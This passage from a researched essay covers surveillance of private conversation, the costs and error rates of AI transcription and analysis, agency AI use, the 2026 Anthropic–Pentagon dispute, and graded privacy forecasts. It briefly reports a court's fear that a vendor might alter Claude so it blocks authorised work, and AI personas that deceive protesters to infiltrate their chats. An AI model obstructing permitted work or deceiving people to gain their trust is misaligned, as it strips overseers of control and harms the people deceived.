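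The timing fits a chilling effect, but other explanations are possible. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney also counted views of English-language articles worldwide, so he could not separate Americans from readers in countries with other reasons for caution.

The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on search volumes for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government or embarrass them in front of friends. After June 2013, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent. This design is better than counting one set of articles because it compares many terms across countries. But Google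 publishes relative volumes rather than the number of searches, and the data can't distinguish people who moved to a more private search engine from people who stopped searching.

In an October 2013 survey by PEN America, a writers' organisation, 24 percent of the roughly 520 American writers who answered reported that they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails. Writers who worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply, and writers are not typical of the public. The security expert Schneier cites this survey in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, arguing that this self-censorship harms whole societies. The movement for gay rights, for example, needed private places to organise before it could win public support. This is a good reason to care about chilling effects, but it does not show how large they are.

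Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) looked for much longer-lasting effects of surveillance in East Germany. The Stasi's district offices had some freedom over how many informants they recruited, so similar neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers. The economists compared such pairs and found that, after reunification, people in counties that had had more informants trusted others and public institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed.

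This is the strongest evidence that surveillance can change a society for decades. It does not measure speech, and East Germany had only 15 districts, so differences between a few district offices that had nothing to do with informants could distort the result. It also concerns informants who reported on their neighbours to a state that could end careers or imprison people, so the findings may have little relevance to a smart speaker that uploads ten seconds of television.

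Interviews provide more direct evidence about private conversation. In a 2024 study by Daragh Murray and colleagues, some activists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe said they avoided sensitive subjects on the telephone or insisted on meeting in person. William Young, a federal judge in Boston, heard similar evidence in a case about the American government's attempts to deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech. Professors testified that they had stopped writing or speaking on the subject, and in September 2025 Young found that officials had intended to frighten people into silence. The threat of arrest probably mattered more to the professors than the monitoring that helped officials choose targets, and they mostly gave up public speech.

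These studies suggest that learning of surveillance has a small and perhaps temporary effect on people when the surveillance seldom has consequences for them. The effect appears to be larger where people know of someone who was punished. No study in any country has measured how much less people say in private.

### How people went on talking

People under surveillance have also found ways around it. Opponents of the East German government held sensitive conversations on walks or with the radio turned up. Chinese internet users wrote "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, until censors learned the code. Some Uyghurs told relatives abroad that someone was "in hospital" to mean that police had detained them. American prisoners use smuggled mobile phones. Russians use VPNs, and Ynetnews' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026)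 describes some carrying several phones to reach blocked apps.

Other East Germans spoke openly on the phone despite the risk. On one day in October 1978, Stasi listeners recorded 783 calls on fourteen lines between East and West Berlin, which East Germans had good reason to suspect were tapped. The listeners learned of one planned escape and four applications to emigrate, and heard enough complaints and opinions for 92 reports on the public mood. How many callers avoided such subjects that day is unknown.

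Workarounds protect people least where whoever is listening punishes people for trying them. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the police data system in Xinjiang treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. A Uyghur who looked for a private way to talk could therefore attract police attention. Many Uyghurs abroad have said that relatives deleted them from WeChat and stopped answering the phone.

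## Does AI remove the need for human listeners?

The Stasi and the NSA both recorded far more conversations than their staff could listen to, and this limit protected most of the people they recorded. Bruce Schneier argues that AI is about to remove that limit.

### Schneier's argument

In 2023 Schneier, in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, compared two jobs for a private detective. A detective who spies on someone plants a bug and reports what the person said. A detective who carries out surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought. The difference is close to the one between content and metadata, and the argument builds on it in four steps:

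1. The internet made surveillance cheap. Phones, bank cards and apps record people's movements, purchases and contacts, and companies keep the records, so an investigator can look back at somebody whom nobody suspected at the time.
2. Spying stayed expensive, because a person still had to listen to each conversation and make sense of it.
3. Language models can summarise an hour-long meeting on one page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and their owners can run as many copies as they can pay for.
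4. Governments and companies can therefore afford to spy on everybody, and they will do so unless laws stop them, which Schneier doubts.

*AI and Spying*, Schneier's later version for a law journal, adds footnotes but changes little. Both versions contain the sentence "We are about to enter the era of mass spying."

The second step was already a little out of date in 2023. NSA documents that The Intercept published in 2015 show that by 2006 the agency's analysts could search recorded calls for particular words with a program called RHINEHART. They still had to guess which words a suspect would use and then listen to the results. With a language model, an analyst can ask about a subject without knowing the words.

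### The price of reading every call

Americans spent about 2.4 trillion minutes on mobile calls in 2023, according to the wireless industry's trade association, CTIA. A person listening 2,000 hours a year would hear 120,000 minutes, so hearing every call once would take 20 million people, about one in eight American workers.

A computer would first turn the speech into text. In 2025 OpenAI charged $0.006 a minute for this, and the chip company Groq charged about $0.0007 to run an open transcription model. A language model would then read the text. People speak roughly 150 words a minute, or about 200 tokens, the word fragments by which companies price their models. In 2025 a cheap model cost about $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and a stronger one cost $3 and $15. If the model writes a summary a tenth as long as the transcript, the yearly bill is:

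minutes × (transcription price + 200 × price per token read + 20 × price per token written)

| Yearly cost for 2.4 trillion minutes | Cheap services | Expensive services |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | $1.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Reading the transcripts | $0.05 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Writing the summaries | $0.02 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $1.7 billion | $16.6 billion |
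| Per resident | $5 | $48 |

The average court-ordered wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963. Software could process a year of calls from between 1,900 and 19,000 people for the same amount. At the lowest cost per person, processing a year of calls from everyone in the United States would take less than 2 percent of the roughly $106 billion that Congress gave the intelligence agencies in 2024. Storing those calls in compressed form would add perhaps $40 million at ordinary cloud prices.

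The estimate is rough. CTIA's total may count a call between two mobiles twice, and it leaves out landlines and internet calls. AI prices have been falling, so the 2025 figures probably overstate today's bill. The comparison with wiretaps is uneven because a wiretap's cost includes getting access to the line, while the table assumes somebody already has the recordings. But even if the true bill were several times higher, a large government could pay it, so the cost premise holds.

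### Mishearing and misreading

Engineers measure transcription software by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number spoken. The rate depends heavily on who is speaking and how. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans, and found an average error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, had an error rate of about 3 percent on clear audiobook recordings but 14 to 18 percent on recorded telephone conversations. In Amharic, the main language of Ethiopia's government, its errors outnumbered the words spoken.

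Newer transcription systems are better and cover far more languages. Meta released one in November 2025 for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of them. Errors at that rate can still damage many words, since one wrong character can spoil a whole word. But a reader can usually follow the gist, which is often enough for an agency that wants to know who talks about what.

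Invented words are a worse problem for an agency looking for threats. Koenecke and other colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1 percent of the Whisper transcripts they examined contained phrases that nobody had spoken. In one, Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings to a remark about a boy and an umbrella. A person checking the recording would notice this at once, but the case for AI listening depends on people checking very few recordings.

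Judging what a speaker means is harder to test, and some of the best public evidence comes from schools. Gaggle, an American company, uses software and human reviewers to check what pupils write in their school accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including more than 200 triggered by homework. A current language model would probably do better with homework, but it would still have only the text, which may not show that friends writing about murder are joking.

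In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 Just Security article, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent. Patel adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. The person under suspicion may then be refused a visa, put on a watchlist or visited by the police.

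### What agencies are known to do with it

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge amounts of public and private data. It says the software can "likely" map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The wording is cautious because the campaign group had to infer this from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' remarks. The heads of the CIA and MI6 were more direct in 2024, when they wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks including summarising and finding key information in a "sea of data", though they did not specify whose data it was.

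American use is easier to date but about as hard to describe. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Defense Department gave companies including Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth $200 million in July 2025. Officials then cleared Anthropic's model, Claude, to handle classified information, and its use spread quickly through the defence and intelligence agencies.

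Lawyers worry most about using such a model on messages that the agencies already hold. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that this erodes the rules protecting Americans whose words turn up in foreign intelligence. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* explains one way this could happen. An agent who searches the Section 702 database for an American must log and justify the search so that the surveillance court can audit it later, but an agent who asks a chatbot to list every message likely to concern terrorism might not have to log anything.

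Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, describes a gap in the rules rather than a known abuse. The gap looks real because the law defines a query as the use of "terms" to retrieve stored communications. A prompt that describes a kind of person fits that definition badly, unlike one that includes somebody's name. The FBI has sharply cut the number of recorded searches for Americans since 2022. If agents moved from searches to prompts, that number could keep falling while they read more.

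Some rules make it harder for intelligence agencies to use AI. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that intelligence guidelines written for searchable files make no sense for models, which do not store individual records. He argues that these guidelines in practice stop agencies from building their own models. The agencies therefore buy commercial models that they can't easily inspect, and they have to accept the seller's terms or find another seller.

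In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had trained its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, using a dataset of about 100 billion Arabic words. The reporters could not establish whether the model was in use. The same outlets later described an older system that gives every text message between Palestinians in the West Bank a risk rating, based on whether it contains suspicious words. Together with the AI search of American prison calls, these are the best-documented cases of software analyzing the private conversations of a whole group.

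### Data that the government buys

American agencies can also get personal data without intercepting anything. Bang and Gallagher reported for Bloomberg in March 2026 that the Defense Department and others buy browsing histories and location data from brokers, who gather them from advertising markets and other tracking systems. In 2020 the news site Motherboard found that the military's Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

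The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this to shorter periods. The agencies say these rulings limit what they can force a company to give them and do not apply to data they buy from brokers. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop them from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant, but the Senate never took it up.

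Most of this data is metadata, so people can still talk privately even if the Pentagon has bought their location data. But several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that, according to Just Security, sometimes includes the contents of people's communications. Language models also make the rest of the data more revealing, because they can recognise people by what they write and how they write it. In recent studies, they matched anonymous accounts to named LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. People who talk freely online under a false name are relying on this kind of identification being expensive.

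### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the defence department fought openly over what AI may do with such data. Anthropic had been the first company to put its models on the military's classified networks. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

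The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not suppliers, decide how the military operates. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that one company could not control the American military's rules. He also considered the ban unnecessary because law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans.

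Amodei answered that the law forbids less than people think. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". The two sides seem to have disagreed about this use of purchased data. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as locations and web browsing. Michael's assurance and Amodei's warning can both be accurate, because the Pentagon does not count purchased data as surveillance.

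Michael had a point about who should decide. A company's terms of service are a poor substitute for a law, since the company can change them and nobody voted for them. They also apply only to the company that insists on them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* notes that the agreement leaves out the NSA.

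The courts have split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked the designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). But the department had also acted under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that action by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude.

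On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). So far the judges have ruled on procurement, retaliation and fair process, but not on whether feeding purchased data on millions of Americans to a language model counts as mass surveillance.

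### The recordings have to come from somewhere

Schneier explains how a listener would understand everybody's conversations, but says less about how the listener would get them. The first step of the argument, that collection is cheap, is true of metadata but much less true of speech. Schneier fills this gap by claiming that Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant are "already always listening" and that the conversations "just aren't being saved yet". But smart speakers send their makers only a small fraction of what they pick up, so the companies don't have a stream of household talk that they could simply start saving.

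Recording all American calls would break the wiretap law, and no broker sells such recordings. Neither a language model nor a detective can read end-to-end encrypted messages in transit. Schneier's claim that "we haven't done anything to limit mass surveillance" is too strong. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and a footnote in the law journal version of his essay mentions the European Union's data protection law.

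These barriers protect Americans from their own government far better than they protect Palestinians or WeChat users, whose messages somebody already holds. AI could also get around encryption by joining the conversation. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months earning people's trust and then enter the Signal groups where protesters make plans. The scenario is hypothetical, but in 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that police near the Mexican border had paid for AI personas, including a fake protester, to chat with suspects online. The site knew of no resulting arrests. Human informers like Osborn's visitor have been scarce partly because each one needs pay and protection.

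### Would the listeners drown?

James Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the Guardian, recalls that the NSA seemed to have more data than it could handle. After spending billions of dollars, it could point to one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab that its phone records programme had helped to uncover. AI might only make the overload worse, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a system scans huge numbers of conversations, just as it does with images.

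If the average call lasts three minutes, Americans' 2.4 trillion minutes of calls a year amount to 800 billion calls. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent call in 10,000 would produce 80 million false alarms a year. If an analyst could dismiss each one in ten minutes, the work would need about 6,700 people, which a large agency could manage. If each took a day to investigate, it would need 320,000 people, roughly eight times the staff of the FBI. AI therefore loosens the limit that labour places on surveillance but doesn't remove it, because people still have to investigate the flagged calls.

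This objection is strong against using AI to search a whole population for unknown terrorists, but much weaker against other uses of the same archive. An official who already dislikes someone can ask for everything that person has said in five years, and false alarms hardly matter because there is only one suspect. The Israeli officer who said the archive of Palestinian calls was where to find an "excuse" for an arrest was describing this kind of search. A government that wants people to be afraid also doesn't need its software to be accurate.

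### Does cheap intelligence end privacy whatever the rules?

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong prompted by Anthropic's refusal, takes a more fatalistic view. Courts and the public judge a search partly by whether it is reasonable, which depends on the resources it takes. Checking the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder would once have wasted an enormous number of police hours. If a model can do it for pennies, the objection weakens. The essay predicts that fear of terrorism will bring the technology in and that other uses will follow.

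It also argues that people can infer much that they were never told. In a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, software correctly guessed from dating photographs whether men were gay in about 80 percent of cases, against about 60 percent for human judges. Critics replied that the software may have relied on grooming and camera angles rather than faces. The writer, who is gay, thinks openness helped gay people gain acceptance. The writer would rather have society tolerate harmless secrets, punish officials who misuse the systems and advise everyone to behave as if somebody were watching. One commenter objected that an opinion that is respectable now may be taboo in fifteen years, when the record of it will still exist.

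The essay is persuasive about inference, since no law can easily stop someone from drawing conclusions from a photograph or a public post. It is less persuasive about conversation, where the listener needs the words themselves, and rules and encryption control who gets them. Cost alone does not determine whether surveillance happens either, since searching phone records was already almost free when Congress ended their bulk collection. AI can also help people hide. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who fears being recognized by their prose can ask a model to rewrite it.

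### Schneier's forecast so far

Schneier's forecast has come true as far as the technology's capability is concerned. Software can transcribe, summarise and sort a whole country's calls at a price a large state could pay, though its errors would matter a great deal to the people it misjudged. Schneier also predicted that companies would be unable to resist using what people say to sell advertisements. Meta's decision to personalise advertisements using people's conversations with its AI assistant, which took effect in December 2025, partly fits this prediction, although those conversations are with Meta's own product rather than with a friend.

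The prediction that governments would spy on everyone gave no date beyond "about to". The West Bank system comes closest to fulfilling it, but that system searches for suspicious words, a method Schneier considered crude. Nobody has shown that any state runs language models over most of its people's conversations. On current evidence, the prediction has come true only in that governments are now able to do this, though one leak could change that conclusion.

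## How did forecasts with dates attached turn out?

Schneier's "about to" set no deadline, and neither did most of the warnings from judges and journalists in the 1960s. Collections of forecasts are a fairer test than famous warnings, especially if the collectors did not pick out the ones that came true.

### Twelve forecasts, graded

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, an Elon professor, and 65 undergraduates compiled it in 2003 with money from Elon and Pew Research. They listed 200 prominent internet figures, spent eight months searching books, newspapers and magazines for those names, and kept every prediction they found, including those by people not on the list. They did not grade the predictions because, according to Elon University, it was too soon to judge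 most of them.

The first eight forecasts in the table below came from keyword searches for surveillance and encryption. Each is by a different person or pair and concerns who will be able to hear or read what people say. They include both hopes and warnings. They are not a random sample, so their success rate can't be generalized to the rest of the database.

The other four forecasts come from three sources. Larry Hunter, then a graduate student in artificial intelligence at Yale, wrote the essay "Public Image" for *Whole Earth Review* in 1985. *The Economist* ran a cover story on the end of privacy on 1 May 1999. That year the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made predictions for 2009 and 2019.

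| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Platt, writer, 1993 | Nobody will escape surveillance, including governments and companies, and crime will fall sharply | None | Cannot be scored |
| Whitfield Diffie, cryptographer, 1993 | Giving government the power to spy on electronic contact will help confine privacy to the wealthy, the powerful and perhaps criminals | None | Cannot be scored |
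| John Perry Barlow, campaigner, 1993 | With the Clipper chip, government will be able to monitor all of a person's behaviour without a warrant | None | Cannot be scored |
| Steven Levy, journalist, 1993 | Widespread cryptography, and nothing else, will leave interceptors with "only gibberish" | None | Came true |
| Dorothy Denning, computer scientist, 1993 | Unless companies regulate encryption, employees will be able to send out secrets undetected | None | Came true |
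| David Farber, computer scientist, 1994 | The odds are even that the law will ban all encryption except Clipper's type | End of the 1990s | Did not come true |
| Bill Gates, head of Microsoft, 1995 | A pocket computer will be able to record every word its owner says or hears | None | Came true |
| Ellen Alderman and Caroline Kennedy, lawyers, 1995 | People can never again expect to lock their communications away | From 1995 on | Did not come true |
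| Larry Hunter, 1985 | The revolution will come from analysing information that people already share | None | Came true |
| The Economist, 1999 | Privacy will go on eroding as consumers trade information for benefits | 2009 | Came true |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Electronic communication will leave a detailed trail of everyone's movements, and unbreakable encryption will be popular | 2009 | Came true for the trail, only as capability for encryption |
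| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | People will use near-unbreakable encryption, but databases will hold practically every move they make | 2019 | Came true |

Some of these grades need explaining. Gates claimed only that a device would be able to record a diary "if you want one". Any phone with a recording app can now do this, though few people have wanted one. Alderman and Kennedy set no end date, but their "never again" covers every year since 1995, so one clear exception, such as encrypted messaging, refutes it. However, their claim also covered personal papers, and it holds up better for papers that people store with online services.

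Diffie and Barlow warned about what would follow if the government got its way over Clipper. It did not, so their predictions cannot be checked. Their warnings may have helped to defeat the chip, though it had other weaknesses. Platt hoped violent crime would fall and expected universal surveillance to cause the drop. Violent crime in the United States did fall by about half between 1993 and 2019, but without universal surveillance.

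Of the eight forecasts, only Farber's has a deadline, and it may not be his. Elon University's entry puts the words "by the end of the decade" in square brackets, so an editor probably added them. Congress never passed such a ban.

### Hunter, The Economist and Kurzweil

Hunter's forecast is the most impressive of the twelve because he explained how the change would happen. He expected companies and officials to work out people's habits and beliefs from card receipts, phone bills and credit records, and told readers "don't look for TV cameras in your bedroom", according to Gizmodo's *Predictions for Privacy in the Age of Facebook (from 1985!)*. They would also sort people into "blocs" by shared acquaintances, and a person's bloc might determine whether they got a perk at work or came under FBI investigation. The NSA's later searches of phone records worked on much the same principle.

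In a 2013 interview with Gizmodo Australia, Hunter said the essay had held up "pretty well". He considered the term "bloc modeling" its least accurate element, since people now call the method social network analysis. His assessment was a little generous, because the essay also predicted that soon everyone would have a public image but "no private lives". The only precise timeframe he gave, five years, was for computers like his to become commonplace.

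In *The End of Privacy as Triumph of Neoliberalism*, Stalder (1999) quoted The Economist's story in order to attack it. According to him, the magazine expected consumers to give privacy away bit by bit over the following decade and thought campaigners were bound to lose. The first part came true for personal records, as Facebook had more than 300 million users by the end of 2009. Stalder objected to the second part because companies choose whether to create data in the first place. His example was Intel's Pentium III, a chip with an identifying number that could be read over the internet. Intel left the number out of its next generation of chips, which supports his view that the loss of privacy was not inevitable in every case.

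Kurzweil's forecasts have been checked the most systematically. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* reports ratings from 34 volunteers, who received 105 statements in random order and scored each from 1 for true to 5 for false. More than half of the predictions turned out to be plainly false, but the statement about encryption and databases had an average rating of 1.4, the second best of the 105. An earlier exercise on his predictions for 2009 had found about as many right as wrong.

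The rating somewhat overstates Kurzweil's accuracy. The instructions told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Part of his statement, that privacy would still be a political issue in 2019, was nearly as certain. The rest was bold for 1999 and proved right, but he had also expected unbreakable encryption to be popular by 2009, which was too early. American police still hardly ever encountered encryption on wiretaps that year.

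### What 2,511 experts expected by 2025

Between November 2013 and January 2014, a few months after Snowden's first disclosures, Pew and Elon asked people who worked on or studied the internet whether policy makers and innovators would create a "secure, popularly accepted, and trusted privacy-rights infrastructure by 2025". The infrastructure also had to leave room for business innovation and profit, and give people easy ways to protect their personal information. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014) reports that 55 percent of the 2,511 people who answered chose no and 45 percent chose yes.

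The researchers had invited more than 12,000 people: experts from earlier rounds, members of mailing lists for internet scholars and activists, and subscribers to Pew's own list. About a fifth replied, and 84 percent of them lived in North America. The sample was not random, and people with strong views on the internet were probably more likely to reply, so the 55 percent cannot be assumed to represent experts in general.

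Those who answered no gave reasons of several kinds:

- Modern life requires people to reveal personal information, and few have the time or money to resist. Kate Crawford, a researcher, expected a divide between "the privacy rich and the privacy poor".
- Countries disagree about privacy and put state security first. John Savage, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought only revolutions would change that.
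- Companies profit from data and governments want it, and connected homes and clothes would supply more.

A yes could mean that privacy would be safe or that people would stop minding its loss. Many who answered yes expected new tools to let people set their own terms with companies. Others expected a backlash. Tom Standage of The Economist compared privacy to financial regulation, which advances after each crisis. A third group thought people would get used to being watched. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, predicted a usable system and also that "continuous monitoring will be the norm". The lawyer Stewart Baker expected practices that shocked people in 2014 to be commonplace by 2025 and no longer bother them much.

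The better answer for 2025 is no. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, and that year Apple's British customers lost its strongest backup encryption. Trust was also low. Pew Research Center reported in 2020 that half of Americans had decided against using some product or service because of privacy worries. *How to Preserve Privacy in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, a 2025 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, assumed that most people find it obvious that they live in an age of mass surveillance. That is one writer's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with a system that the public accepts.

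Someone could still defend answering yes. Europeans have had legal rights over their data under a shared law since 2018, apps have had to ask iPhone owners for permission to track them since 2021, and encrypted messengers are widely used. A European who cares mainly about legal rights might call that an infrastructure, while an American who cares about data brokers would not. The question didn't specify a country or a way to measure trust or acceptance.

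The wording also made a yes unlikely, because the system had to be secure, accepted, trusted, good for business and easy to use. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The true figure would be higher because the conditions are linked. For example, people are more likely to accept a system they trust.

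### Scoring a probability

A forecast that gives a probability needs a finer measure than right or wrong. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, the Brier score is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 1, so lower is better. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

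Treated as a probability, the 45 percent in the canvass scores (0.45 − 0)² = 0.2025 if the answer is no and (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 if it is yes. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. Depending on how one reads 2025, the experts therefore did about 0.05 better than a coin toss (if no) or about 0.05 worse (if yes). Farber's even odds on a ban score 0.25, and would have scored the same if the ban had passed. Two questions are too few to show a forecaster's skill.

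The 45 percent is the share of respondents who answered yes, not a probability. They chose yes or no, and nobody asked how sure they were. Suppose everyone chose the outcome they thought likelier. If all 2,511 had put the chance at 45 percent, all of them would have answered no. Those who answered yes could have had any probability from 50 to 100 percent in mind, and those who answered no anything from 0 to 50. The average belief could therefore lie anywhere between 22.5 percent (0.45 × 50) and 72.5 percent (0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 50). With an outcome of no, the first would score about 0.05 and the second about 0.53, so the same poll result could reflect a very good forecast or a very bad one.

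### Which kinds of claim did well

Forecasts that organisations would collect and analyse more information did best. Hunter, The Economist and Kurzweil all made one. In an earlier canvass in 2004, 59 percent of the experts expected more government and business surveillance within ten years as computers spread into phones, cars, appliances and clothing, according to Elon University. By 2014 this was plainly true of phones, though hardly of clothing. Such forecasts are easier to get right because services produce records in their ordinary work, without anyone deciding to spy, and because even a small increase would make them correct.

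Predictions of universal listening did worse. According to an entry in Elon University's database, Farber also predicted in 1994 that government intervention would lead to the online equivalent of "mikes in our living and bedrooms". He gave no date, so the forecast can't strictly be proven wrong. The real microphones now in those rooms are mostly in smart speakers that people bought for themselves.

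Even forecasters who were right about the direction of change could get the date wrong. Doc Searls of Harvard's Berkman Center told the 2014 canvass that a privacy infrastructure would exist within three to five years, and it did not. In a 1994 article, the sociologist Gary Marx listed eight surveillance technologies for the coming decade. In a note added in 2020, Marx (1994) counts only one miss, a medical smart card, and takes credit for anticipating Alexa, but Amazon's speaker arrived twenty years after the article, a decade past his deadline. He also listed commercial satellite pictures that could show a baseball, which is about 7 centimetres across, but the sharpest satellites on the market in 2020 resolved about 30 centimetres.

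The pessimists of 2014 underestimated encryption. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought inconvenience or cost would limit privacy services to "the sophisticated 1%" of internet users. Crawford considered it very unlikely that most people would get real control over their information for free. They were largely right about personal data in general, which was their subject, but within about two years they were wrong about the content of messages, because WhatsApp's encryption was free and automatic.

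## How much did law and norms slow the surveillance of conversation?

Predictions that all conversation would be monitored have proved much less accurate than predictions that files of personal records would keep growing. Laws against eavesdropping are the obvious reason, but there are at least six other possible explanations, and each would leave different historical evidence.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it mattered most |
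|---|---|
| Law | Listeners hear less from people with legal protection than from people without it, and listening drops when a rule takes effect |
| Social norms | Listening drops after public outrage, even where no rule changes |
| Cost and labour | Listening grows whenever it gets cheaper, whatever the rules |
| Technical limits | Listening stalls when networks change and resumes when engineers catch up |
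| Encryption and market choice | Content gets harder to reach as people choose protected products |
| Exaggeration by forecasters | Opened archives reveal less listening than critics alleged |
| Secrecy | Opened archives reveal more listening than officials admitted |

### The same equipment under different rules

American prisons record almost every telephone call their inmates make. Recording calls outside prison would cost no more, and a large agency could easily afford to store them, so neither cost nor technical limits can explain why nobody is known to record them all. The law is at least part of the reason. Prisons can rely on callers' implied consent, but secretly recording strangers' calls is a crime. Control of the network also matters, because a prison picks one telephone company for everybody inside, while people outside can switch carriers or use an encrypted app.

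The law had much less effect on how many of those prison recordings anyone heard. Staff could legally play almost all of them, but for decades they left most unplayed because they had no time. The comparison suggests that law is the main limit on recording, while the amount of listening depends mostly on the labour available.

American agencies also treat their own residents and foreigners differently. In 2025, ODNI counted 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702, but only 49 citizens or permanent residents among the targets for whom agents had to show a judge probable cause. A foreigner abroad was about 300 times as likely to be a target as a citizen or permanent resident. Much of that gap exists because the agencies' job is to spy on foreigners, while police handle most American suspects. Adding the 1,735 wiretap orders in criminal cases cuts the ratio to about eight. But this division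 of work can't explain the whole gap, since the NSA spied on many Americans before the 1978 law restrained it.

Laws did much less to slow surveillance when nobody enforced them. When Samuel Dash and two colleagues studied American wiretapping in the late 1950s, some states banned it, some allowed it, and many had no law on it. Dash found police tapping in all three kinds of state. In Los Angeles, where the state banned tapping, police hired private detectives to help. In Boston and New Orleans, where the law was loose, police tapped often but kept the taps out of official documents and trials. They had an understanding to do so with the telephone companies, which wanted customers to trust their lines. Bans clearly did not stop tapping, though Dash's counts were not precise enough to detect a modest difference between states.

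### Before and after a rule

The 1934 federal ban on wiretapping was almost total on paper, but according to Herman Schwartz, a law professor, it had little effect because the Justice Department interpreted it so narrowly. The department was also responsible for prosecuting federal agents who broke the ban. Title III was more permissive, but it required a judge's order and a public report for each tap, so officials who broke the rules had more to hide.

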